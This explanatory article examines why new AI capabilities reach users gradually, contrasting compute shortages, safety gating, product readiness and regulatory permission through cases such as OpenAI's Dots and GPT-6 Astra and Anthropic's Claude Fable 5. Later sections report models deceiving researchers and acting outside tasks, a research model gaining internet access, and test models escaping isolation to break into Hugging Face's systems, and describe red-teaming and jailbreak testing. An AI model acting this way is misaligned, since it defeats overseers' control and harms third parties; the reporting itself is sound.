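# Why new AI capabilities reach users gradually, and how to tell a compute shortage from a safety decision

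## What a gradual rollout is and what can cause it

AI developers often show a new capability in public weeks or months before most of their customers can use it. A *rollout* is the process of opening a finished or nearly finished capability to successive groups of users. It ends at *general availability*, when any customer can use the capability, subject only to price and ordinary terms.

OpenAI's Dots are a recent example. A Dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working after the user has closed the app. It can browse the web, send emails or buy things through accounts the user has connected. OpenAI demonstrated Dots on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its yearly event for software developers. At first, users with personal accounts needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). Subscribers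 to the $20 Plus plan, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, had to wait about nine weeks, until 2 December.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company started with Pro because the feature takes a lot of computing and because a small launch would help the company and its users learn what people do with it, Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026). In December, OpenAI added that work with Pro users had made Dots more reliable, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Ortiz attributed the European delay to the extra time that regulatory approvals took. These reasons can all be true at once, which leaves open which one set each date and how much of that an outsider can work out.

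The reason for a gradual rollout matters when judging the developer. A company that holds a model back until its safeguards work is exercising restraint, but one that is waiting for chips may look equally cautious from outside, even though it will release the model as soon as the chips arrive.

### Running a model for users

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that does arithmetic on them. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with powerful enough hardware can run the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let users send requests over the internet. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these arrangements into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Most consumer AI products are in the middle of that range, where the developer hosts the model and the user sees only an interface.

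Every request to a hosted model uses some of the developer's hardware. The model's weights have to sit in the memory of specialised chips. The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token takes another round of arithmetic. One set of chips can handle many people's requests together, but past a limit, answers slow down or the developer has to turn requests away. *Inference capacity* is the chips, memory and power a developer can devote to this work.

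Dots use more of that capacity than a chat does, and for longer. Forlini reported in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (2026) that each Dot has its own cloud computer. At first, every task ran on GPT-6 Astra, a very large model that OpenAI had released in September. In early November, OpenAI began routing some tasks to a smaller model. Later that month it released GPT-6.2 Sol, which by OpenAI's figures costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. If that ratio held across all Dot tasks, the same hardware budget would cover roughly seven times as many. The Pro plan costs five times as much as Plus, so a saving of that size could plausibly move a feature from Pro to Plus.

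### The forms a rollout takes

In the simplest form, the developer switches the feature on for a random 1% of accounts, then for 10%, then for everyone. With a waitlist, people sign up and the developer admits them in batches. Other rollouts go by subscription tier or country, or start with organisations or people the developer has vetted. A *gate* is a condition someone must meet to get access, such as payment or location.

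Developers usually combine gates. Google previewed Genie 3, a model that generates explorable virtual worlds, in August 2025 and let trusted testers try it. In January 2026, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced a prototype for US subscribers to AI Ultra, one of Google's paid plans. In May, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) announced its expansion to Ultra subscribers in the rest of the world. Over those nine months, Google used gates based on trust, payment and geography. OpenAI also tested Dots with selected Plus subscribers before the full Plus launch, as *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reported on 20 November.

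People can get around access limits. Solaiman points out that people share passwords and screens, and that a developer cannot fully monitor this. The developer of a hosted model can at least revoke access, but not once the weights are out. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted phase.

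### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

A *staged release* is a rollout that a developer splits into steps so that it can study or reduce risks between them. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, made the idea well known. OpenAI had built it in four sizes, measured in parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, that month. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI held the larger ones back because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. Larger models wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI treated size as a rough measure of danger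 and used findings from each model to decide about releasing the next.

Outside researchers did much of the work between steps. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. In its post on the final release, OpenAI said the small size of that last increase made it more inclined to publish. But a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company judged too low to rely on alone. The company also monitored online forums and found talk of misuse but hardly any sign that anyone was acting on it, though Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-level groups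 would be hard to spot.

OpenAI published anyway, partly because of these findings. Students at Brown University had also already released a similar model, so further delay would have protected less and less. Others had put out larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it kept to its planned November release to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. In August, it had said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, might change the last step.

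GPT-2 is also a useful reference point because a shortage of computing capacity can't explain the wait. Users downloaded the weights and ran them on their own machines, so OpenAI needed no extra chips to serve them and could have published all four sizes in February. Compute can almost never be ruled out this clearly for hosted products.

Software companies had already been releasing new versions gradually for years, but to catch technical faults rather than misuse. In what engineers call a canary release, the company sends a new version to a small share of users and watches for crashes and slow responses. It then widens the release if the version works well or restores the old one if it doesn't. These faults show up in the logs within hours or days, and the first users are best chosen at random so that the results predict what will happen to everyone else. Misuse is slower to appear and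 harder to measure. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on the social effects of a system takes weeks or months, sometimes years. When a capability is dangerous, it is also better to choose first users whom the developer has reason to trust than to choose them at random.

The two practices can look the same to someone who is waiting, and they also overlap. When Altman spoke of learning how people use Dots, he could have meant learning about faults, risks or what customers like.

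### Four conditions and one date

Four kinds of unmet condition can hold a release back.

A rollout can be gradual because the developer lacks *capacity*. It cannot yet serve the next group of users with the hardware it has, or cannot do so at a cost it will accept. More chips or a cheaper model would fix this.

Safety work can make a rollout gradual when the developer has not finished testing for dangerous abilities or building *safeguards*, the measures that prevent misuse of the model or harmful actions by it. Many developers have written policies with *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards.

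*Product readiness*: the feature is still too slow, too unreliable or not useful enough to ship, quite apart from safety and capacity.

A rollout can be gradual because the company first needs *outside permission*, usually from a regulator or a government. When OpenAI prepared a staggered launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it objected to a "government access process" becoming the normal route, according to the headline of Barlow's *We don't believe this kind of government access process* (2026).

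These conditions sometimes overlap. A Dot that books the wrong train is unreliable and one that a malicious website can trick into sending money is unsafe, but the same engineering work might fix both problems. More than one condition can also be unmet at the same time. OpenAI, for example, cited both safety and infrastructure when it delayed ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024.

A simple model keeps the causes apart. Write T_capacity for the date on which the developer has enough capacity for a given group of users, and define the other three dates in the same way. The group can get access only when all four conditions hold, so the release date is the latest of the four:

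T = max(T_capacity, T_safety, T_product, T_permission)

The condition with the latest date is the *binding constraint*. Easing any other condition changes nothing. Take an invented developer that demonstrates an agent on 1 March and then meets its conditions as follows:

| Condition | Date met | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Product readiness | 20 March | 56 |
| Outside permission | 1 April | 44 |
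| Safety work | 10 April | 35 |
| Capacity | 15 May | 0 |

The release comes on 15 May, when the chips arrive. Finishing the safety work early, on 20 March, wouldn't change that date, and neither would finishing it a month late, on 10 May. Earlier chip delivery would bring the release forward, but no further than 10 April, when the safety work is due to finish. If the chips arrive two weeks early, the release moves to 1 May. If they arrive eight weeks early, on 20 March, it moves forward by only five weeks.

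Suppose a journalist asks on 1 April why users are still waiting. The developer could truthfully answer "We are still testing for safety" or "We are short of chips", but only the shortage explains why the wait lasts until May. A developer can therefore give an honest reason that is not the cause of the delay, and checking that the reason is true will not reveal this.

The model simplifies real launches, in which the four dates affect one another. Safeguards that check every request need their own chips, so better safety can push T_capacity back, while a smaller, cheaper model brings T_capacity forward but needs fresh testing. Teams may also slow down once they know that something else will hold up the launch, which makes their own finishing date look later than it had to be. A company can also hold back a finished product for commercial reasons, so T is only the earliest possible launch date.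 According to *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI launched more than 20 products at DevDay, and they probably did not all become ready in the same week.

The formula applies to one group of users at a time, which helps explain the Dots rollout. American Pro subscribers had Dots from September. European Pro subscribers waited nine weeks longer for the same product at a price that was no lower, so permission probably explains the delay, which fits Ortiz's account. Permission can't explain why American Plus subscribers waited. OpenAI said they were waiting for a more reliable product and more efficient models, and whichever came last determined the launch date. The timing suggests it was the efficient models, and so that capacity was the constraint. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that wider access would take a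 breakthrough in computing efficiency. The more efficient models arrived around the middle of the month, the Plus test was under way by the 20th and the full Plus launch followed on 2 December. But OpenAI was also refining the product with Pro users during those weeks, so the timing is only weak evidence for capacity.

### When, who and how much

Whether a new AI capability is "out" depends on when access opens, who gets it, and how much each person may use. Each of these can have a different cause, even within a single launch.

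OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra gradually. It introduced the model on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Plus subscribers began to get it the next day, but only in ChatGPT's tools for long tasks and for programming, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. To use it in the ordinary chat window, an individual needed a Pro plan, which allowed 50 messages a week at $100 a month or 200 a week at $200. Plus subscribers could buy credits for more use, but OpenAI stated that they could not buy earlier access.

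OpenAI had both safety and capacity reasons for releasing Astra gradually. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, and a spokesperson also mentioned computing capacity, since the model is very large. The two reasons may explain different parts of the launch. Starting with a small set of organisations fits a concern about hacking. A message limit that rises with the price a customer pays fits a shortage of chips better than a safety concern, because paying more doesn't make a customer more trustworthy.

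The more computing each user gets, the fewer users a developer can also admit. If N people each use an average amount u of computing, N × u must stay within the developer's capacity C. The developer can wait for C to grow, or cut u and admit more people now. Google cut u for its world generator by capping each session at 60 seconds, reasoning that every session occupies its own chip and a short limit lets more people try it, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Project Genie, an Experimental Tool for AI-Built Interactive Worlds*. Ignoring gaps between users, one chip can host 60 of these sessions an hour, compared with six if each lasted ten minutes.

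Limits of this kind often outlast the rollout. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users up to three active scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day and within flexible time windows (*ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 2026). These users had the feature, but only in small amounts and partly at times that suited OpenAI. OpenAI also offered extra usage to make up for the wait for Astra. On the evening of 3 September, the day before Altman called the launch "messy", it promised paying customers one extra reset of their usage limits for every day they went without the model.

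## How a shortage of computing capacity slows a rollout

### From demand to chips

Before a launch, a developer can estimate how many chips the new feature will need:

chips needed = (users × requests per day × tokens per request × peak factor) / (tokens per second per chip × 86,400)

The first three terms, multiplied together, give the number of tokens users need in a day, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The peak factor is the traffic at the busiest moment divided by the average. It matters because people in the same region tend to work at the same hours, and computing capacity left unused overnight can't be saved for noon.

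Suppose 10 million people each make 10 requests a day, and each request takes 2,000 tokens. That comes to 200 billion tokens a day, or an average of about 2.3 million a second. If peak demand is 2.5 times the average, the busiest moment takes about 5.8 million tokens a second. If one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second across all the users it serves at once, the launch needs about 5,800 chips. These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out the work of reading long prompts and the spare machines that cover breakdowns, so a real launch would need more chips.

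Suppose instead that the feature is an agent that works in the background. Each user gives it two tasks a day, but each task takes 100,000 tokens because the model browses, writes and checks its own work. The peak factor might fall to 1.5, since some tasks continue into quiet hours. A larger model would need more chips for the same work, because each chip would produce fewer tokens per second.

| Launch to 10 million users | Requests per user per day | Tokens per request | Peak factor | Tokens per second per chip | Chips needed |
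|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 10 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 5,800 |
| Chat, larger model | 10 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 250 | 23,100 |
| Agent | 2 | 100,000 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 34,700 |
| Agent, larger model | 2 | 100,000 | 1.5 | 250 | 138,900 |

A developer with 5,800 chips could offer the chat feature to all 10 million people, but could offer the agent on the larger model to only about 420,000 of them, or one in 24. To reach the rest, it needs more chips or a model that uses less computing capacity per user. Access expands in stages because both tend to arrive in stages.

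New models often raise both numbers. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, can work unaided for longer than any earlier Claude model. Fast Company Middle East also pointed out that users give systems longer and messier jobs as the systems improve. This makes the number of tokens per request hard to forecast from how people used the previous model.

Developers have to forecast demand because they often buy computing capacity before they know how much they will need, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If they buy too much, their margins shrink, and if they buy too little, customers leave. A signed contract doesn't provide working chips straight away either. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is online. Local opposition, slow grid connections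 or construction problems can hold up a data centre, and the developer may then have to limit usage. Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its compute, compete with it and could put their own needs first (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

### Opportunity cost

The chips that could run a new feature are usually already in use. They may be running older models, processing business customers' requests or training the next model. If a developer moves them to the new feature, the *opportunity cost* of the launch is the value of the best alternative use it gives up.

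Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. As a rough example with invented speeds, a chip that generates 1,000 tokens a second would produce 3.6 million an hour, so Anthropic could earn $180 an hour using it for Fable 5. If the same chip could run Opus 4.8 at 2,000 tokens a second, it would also bring in $180 an hour, and Anthropic would gain no revenue by switching it to Fable 5. An hour spent serving a subscriber who has already paid for the month brings in no extra money, and neither does an hour of training, though the company's next model may depend on it.

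In August 2025, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, Altman told ten journalists at an on-the-record dinner in San Francisco that OpenAI had better models, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity", according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, an excerpt from The Verge's account, also quotes him as saying "We're out of GPUs", meaning the graphics processors that run most AI models. The restaurant was loud, and Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* is based partly on handwritten notes. Published versions of another remark from that evening differ by a few words, so the general meaning of these quotations is more reliable than their exact wording.

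"No capacity" meant that OpenAI had no computing power left over after the uses it ranked higher. That same week, as Platformer reported, it brought back older models and raised paying users' limits on some of its more compute-intensive ones. It was also still training new models, and Altman said the cost of training kept the company from making a profit, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025).

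Altman also had reasons to stress the shortage. At the same dinner he said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and he was answering critics who took GPT-5's modest gains as a sign that progress had stalled. The reporters had no way to check that better models existed. He also made a more specific claim, that traffic from software developers had doubled within 48 hours and was then limited by computing capacity. This is better evidence because it describes strain on a service that customers were already using.

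### Traces of a shortage

A developer short of chips has to reduce one of the terms in the formula, and outsiders can see most of the ways it might do so.

A developer short of computing capacity can admit fewer users. A token costs the same to produce whoever asks for it, so the shortage gives the developer no reason to check who its users are. The developer does have a strong reason to favour those who pay most per token, so access depends on payment.

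Customers who pay by use should also fare better than subscribers. Developers sell most pay-by-use access through an *API*, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model, and they charge for every token. Each extra API request brings in money, while a subscriber's extra request uses the same chips and brings in none. The per-token price also discourages wasteful use. In a shortage, I expect the developer to keep the API open and restrict flat-rate plans.

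Usage caps, such as GPT-6 Astra's weekly message limits and Project Genie's 60-second sessions, reduce how much each user can ask for.

Peak-hour limits lower the peak factor. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude users would use up their five-hour session limits much faster at busy times, days after it had doubled the limits for off-peak use, according to The AI Economy's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026). In the chat example above, cutting the peak factor from 2.5 to 2 would save about 1,160 of the 5,800 chips, even if people sent the same number of requests over the day. Peak-hour limits are a clearer sign of a shortage than the others, because the danger of a request doesn't depend on the time of day.

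If the developer doesn't cut demand enough, the service slows down or fails. The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and that its products became less reliable as server capacity fell behind. By late April, users faced tighter limits and periodic outages, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026).

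Restrictions should also ease soon after new hardware comes online or the model becomes more efficient, as they did for Dots after OpenAI's more efficient models arrived in November.

### Claude Fable 5 on subscription plans

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, less than two months after those reports of outages. API customers and businesses on consumption-based Enterprise plans had full access from the first day. Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise subscriptions included the model at no extra cost only through 22 June. After that, subscribers would need to buy usage credits on top of their subscription to use it.

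Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". It promised to extend the period if capacity allowed and said it aimed to make Fable 5 a standard part of subscriptions once it had enough capacity.

The launch of Fable 5 showed most of the signs of a shortage, which could explain why access was open-ended on the API but temporary for subscribers. Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, has the same underlying model and price as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted, but Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted organisations. A shortage can't explain why any paying developer could use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, because the two models need roughly the same computing per token.

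Subscribers had the model for only three days before a US government order led Anthropic to suspend it. When it returned on 1 July, they could spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on it through 7 July and would need credits after that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mehta (2026) pointed out in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that Anthropic, not the government, decided on this second cutoff.

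Anthropic then postponed the cutoff twice. Hours before the 7 July deadline, it extended access to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). On 12 July it extended access again, to 19 July, and said it would keep weekly limits in Claude Code, its programming tool, 50% higher until then, Willison (2026) reported. Users were growing tired of short, last-minute renewals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic extends Claude Fable 5 access to July 19 amid user backlash*. Subscribers had the model under these temporary terms for about three weeks, instead of the two Anthropic had first planned.

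The lasting terms began on 20 July. Max and Team Premium subscribers kept access to Fable 5 for up to half of their usage limits. Pro and Team Standard subscribers needed credits to use it and received a one-time $100 credit, as Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) explained. At $50 per million output tokens, $100 buys at most 2 million tokens, enough for 20 of the 100,000-token tasks in the earlier example.

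The temporary 50% bonus ended on 20 July, which cut regular limits by a third, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Max subscribers gained permanent access to Fable 5 but could use a third less of it each week. If the normal weekly limit is 100 units, a Max subscriber could use 75 of 150 units on Fable 5 with the bonus, and 50 of 100 units after it ended.

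In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* still listed the same basic terms for Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Max plans, the newer Ultra plan and premium seats on Team and older Enterprise plans include the models for up to half of the weekly limits. Fable models use up those limits faster than other Claude models do. Pro subscribers and people with standard seats still pay with credits, and free accounts have no access.

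### Shortage or pricing

Anthropic could have chosen these terms to earn more money, even if it had chips to spare, and it had reasons to want more revenue in June. The Next Web noted that Fable 5 launched shortly after the company filed confidentially for its stock-market listing. Forlini reported that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, and that the company says in its prospectus that it is working to improve the ratio between the two. Moving heavy users from a flat fee to credits improves that ratio.

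Rising costs could have the same effect. A flat fee that covered a month of chatting may not cover a month of long agent tasks. Google, GitHub and OpenAI also tightened usage limits on their plans in the first half of 2026, and Fast Company Middle East linked the trend to the cost of running agents. A developer might have enough chips for everyone but lose money on each heavy subscriber.

The most direct test would be to check how busy the chips are. In a shortage, they are full at peak hours and a new user displaces an existing one. If the developer only wants more revenue, some chips can sit idle while the paywall remains. Outsiders can't see chip use, but they can see whether the developer's other products are under strain, as Anthropic's were in the spring of 2026. A company with idle chips would gain nothing from outages that drive away paying customers, and would have little reason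 to limit people more at busy hours than at quiet ones. A shortage is therefore likely in the months before Fable 5. This doesn't prove that it lasted into June, but launching a more demanding model probably wouldn't have relieved it.

The evidence from July is more mixed. Anthropic was running its 50% bonus while it was preparing to take Fable 5 out of subscriptions, and a company without spare chips would not normally raise its limits. The change of plan also followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Decoder described as similar in performance at a third of the cost. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that this release made Anthropic's original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model.

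A rival's launch can free some of Anthropic's capacity by drawing customers away, and it can make keeping the remaining subscribers worth more than another use of the same hardware, but it doesn't give Anthropic any more chips. Willison, who accepted that worries about capacity had driven the original plan, wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to keep its new promise. The reversal is therefore compatible with a real shortage, but it suggests that Anthropic had some freedom to decide who was affected. New hardware may also have helped. Anthropic signed a series of computing deals with SpaceX between May and October, according to Forlini, though the signing dates don't show when the chips came into use.

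For Pro subscribers, the case for a shortage has weakened since then. In August, a press report reproduced in the Link mailing list's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* described slower take-up of Fable 5 than of earlier models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as slow for the company. Growth that large still takes a lot of new capacity, so these figures alone don't show that Anthropic had spare chips.

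The launch of Fable 5.2 on 9 November is better evidence. Anthropic gave Pro and Team Standard subscribers a week of access to Fable models, for up to half of their weekly limits, and subscribers on higher plans between one and three resets of their Fable limits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*, a German-language help page. Launch weeks tend to be busy, so a company with no spare chips would be unlikely to choose one for a giveaway. Anthropic could have borrowed chips from training for a week without being able to do so all year. Even so, a free week followed by a return to credits looks more like a trial meant to sell upgrades than a response to a shortage. Limited capacity is probably the main reason for the limits Anthropic announced in June, while price and the cost of serving heavy users probably explain more of why Pro subscribers still pay extra in December.

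## How safety testing and safeguards slow a rollout

Safety work is harder to schedule than adding hardware. A developer that is short of chips can usually work out how many more users it can serve after the next delivery. Nobody knows beforehand what a safety test will find, and a bad result means fixing the problem and testing again.

### From the first tests to wider access

Developers first test what the model can do, both during training and before release. They try to draw out its full ability, since a weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, because employees and automated training runs are already using it then.

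According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity either by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turning them into working attacks without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

Deciding whether a model meets a definition like this takes time. When OpenAI tested the model that became GPT-6 Astra, it scored 100% on a benchmark for attacking known software flaws. The company worried that the training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a second benchmark from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes. On 7 August 2026, before reaching a final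 answer, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level and immediately tightened its rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

The developer then builds safeguards and tries to break them. OpenAI, for example, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers alongside it, and searches past activity for signs of abuse. Staff and outside testers attack these defences, a practice called *red-teaming*. They look for *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and especially for universal ones, which work on almost any harmful request. When they find a jailbreak, the developer fixes the weakness, reruns the earlier attacks to check that they still fail, and starts a new round. Testing could continue indefinitely, because failed attacks don't prove that the next one will fail. Someone has to decide when to stop, so this is probably the hardest step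 for an outsider to predict the length of.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue, make the decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

OpenAI added a formal rule to this process on 18 November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's life into research, staff use and release. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model can move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The protections change from stage to stage, partly because the model can reach more. In the table, *alignment* means getting the model itself to behave as its developers intend.

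| Stage | How people use the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it | An isolated environment with no internet | Isolation, monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees use it for everyday work | The internet, the company's Slack, its source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| Release | Individuals and organisations use it | Whatever its users connect it to | Alignment, classifiers, investigations after the fact |

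Staff use also serves as a trial run. OpenAI watches how the model behaves in real work and, before release, reviews the warnings its monitors raised. It then runs more safety tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

The November rule partly made existing practice official. Astra had already needed to pass a mandatory alignment evaluation before most employees could use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, adds that staff access began with a restricted period. So the rule can't have caused the wait for Astra, but much the same checks may have contributed to it.

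Some models fail these checks. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a major improvement at working without human help. It dropped the launch after the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relied on a Wall Street Journal report. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A chip shortage is an unlikely cause, since a company that lacks chips can ration a model instead of cancelling it. Product readiness is harder to separate from safety, because an agent that disregards instructions is also a poor product.

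An accident with one model can delay others. On 20 September 2026, a research model got limited internet access through a badly configured part of its training environment. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, 日本時事新聞 reported. A model waiting to be tested during those 11 days would have been delayed even if nothing was wrong with it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, proposes another checkpoint, where developers would have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it.

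Once a model has passed its safety tests, the developer usually opens it to a small group and monitors for misuse that the tests missed and for how often the safeguards block harmless users. Because attackers are rare among the users of any popular product, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, attackers account for 100 of every million sessions, and a classifier catches 99 of them but also flags 4% of harmless sessions. It would flag about 40,000 harmless sessions, so only about one flag in 400 would be correct. To reduce false alarms without letting attackers through, the developer needs to see which ordinary requests trigger the classifier, and it learns that mostly from real users. Expansion therefore tends to come after a period of use and an update to the safeguards.

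### Traces of a safety gate

A developer that limits access for safety reasons should care who its users are and what they want to do, so it will ask for an employer or a purpose as well as payment details. OpenAI does this in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. In August 2026 it split the programme into two tiers and gave partners in the higher tier a more advanced cybersecurity model, according to Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026).

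Vetting customers can also help a company sell its products. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). It also vets customers for GPT-6 Rosalind, a life sciences model that costs three times as much as its predecessor. An application form alone is therefore weak evidence of a safety decision. The evidence is stronger if the company rejects customers who can pay but lack a suitable purpose.

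Another sign of a safety decision is that the developer releases most of a model's abilities but withholds the dangerous ones. A compute shortage doesn't produce this pattern, because an answer about hacking uses about as much computing as an equally long answer about tax law. Refusing hacking requests therefore saves almost no computing unless they are very common or very long.

Safety work also leaves documents, usually a policy with thresholds published before the developer built the model and test results published at release. A policy that predates the model is useful evidence because the company wrote it without knowing which launch it would delay. However, the developer also designs most of the tests and decides what counts as passing. The documents show that the work took place, but only the dates can suggest whether it delayed the launch.

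Access should also widen after the safeguards improve. New chips often arrive during the same weeks, so this sign of a safety decision is clearest when the developer can name the new safeguard and explain which risk it reduces.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so they show the gap in abilities more clearly than any other launch. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of software and critical infrastructure.

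In Fable 5, classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, the practice of copying a model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier finds such a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performs essentially as well as Mythos 5. Glasswing partners use the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned a third version, for selected biology researchers, that would remove the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep the cybersecurity ones.

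The distillation classifier's purpose is less clear. Anthropic argues, plausibly, that a copied model could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards, but the classifier also protects the company from competitors.

Anthropic released Mythos 5's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group in April and said it hoped to offer abilities of that level to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Access widened two months later, together with new classifiers, as would be expected if safety had been the reason for the limit. But the new models also cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, so they may have been cheaper to run, and it's impossible to tell from the dates alone which change mattered more.

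Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders to look for weaknesses. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Other outside testers found none that worked on long tasks, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short first test. Another partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

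This is good evidence that casual misuse would fail. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because 25 people working full time reach 1,000 hours in a week, and a popular model will face more hostile effort than that soon after launch. Anthropic accepted that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. For the same reason, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including from business customers, to spot attacks spread over many requests.

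Anthropic also chose speed over precision with Fable 5. It redirected most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, and promised to narrow the restriction later, rather than delay the launch until its classifiers could tell ordinary biology from dangerous biology. This made T_safety earlier but the product less useful to biologists. Safety work can therefore limit a launch without delaying it, much as a usage cap lets a developer with few chips admit people sooner. The launch date alone doesn't show these limits.

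### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The delay to GPT-6 Astra began with an accident involving other models. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

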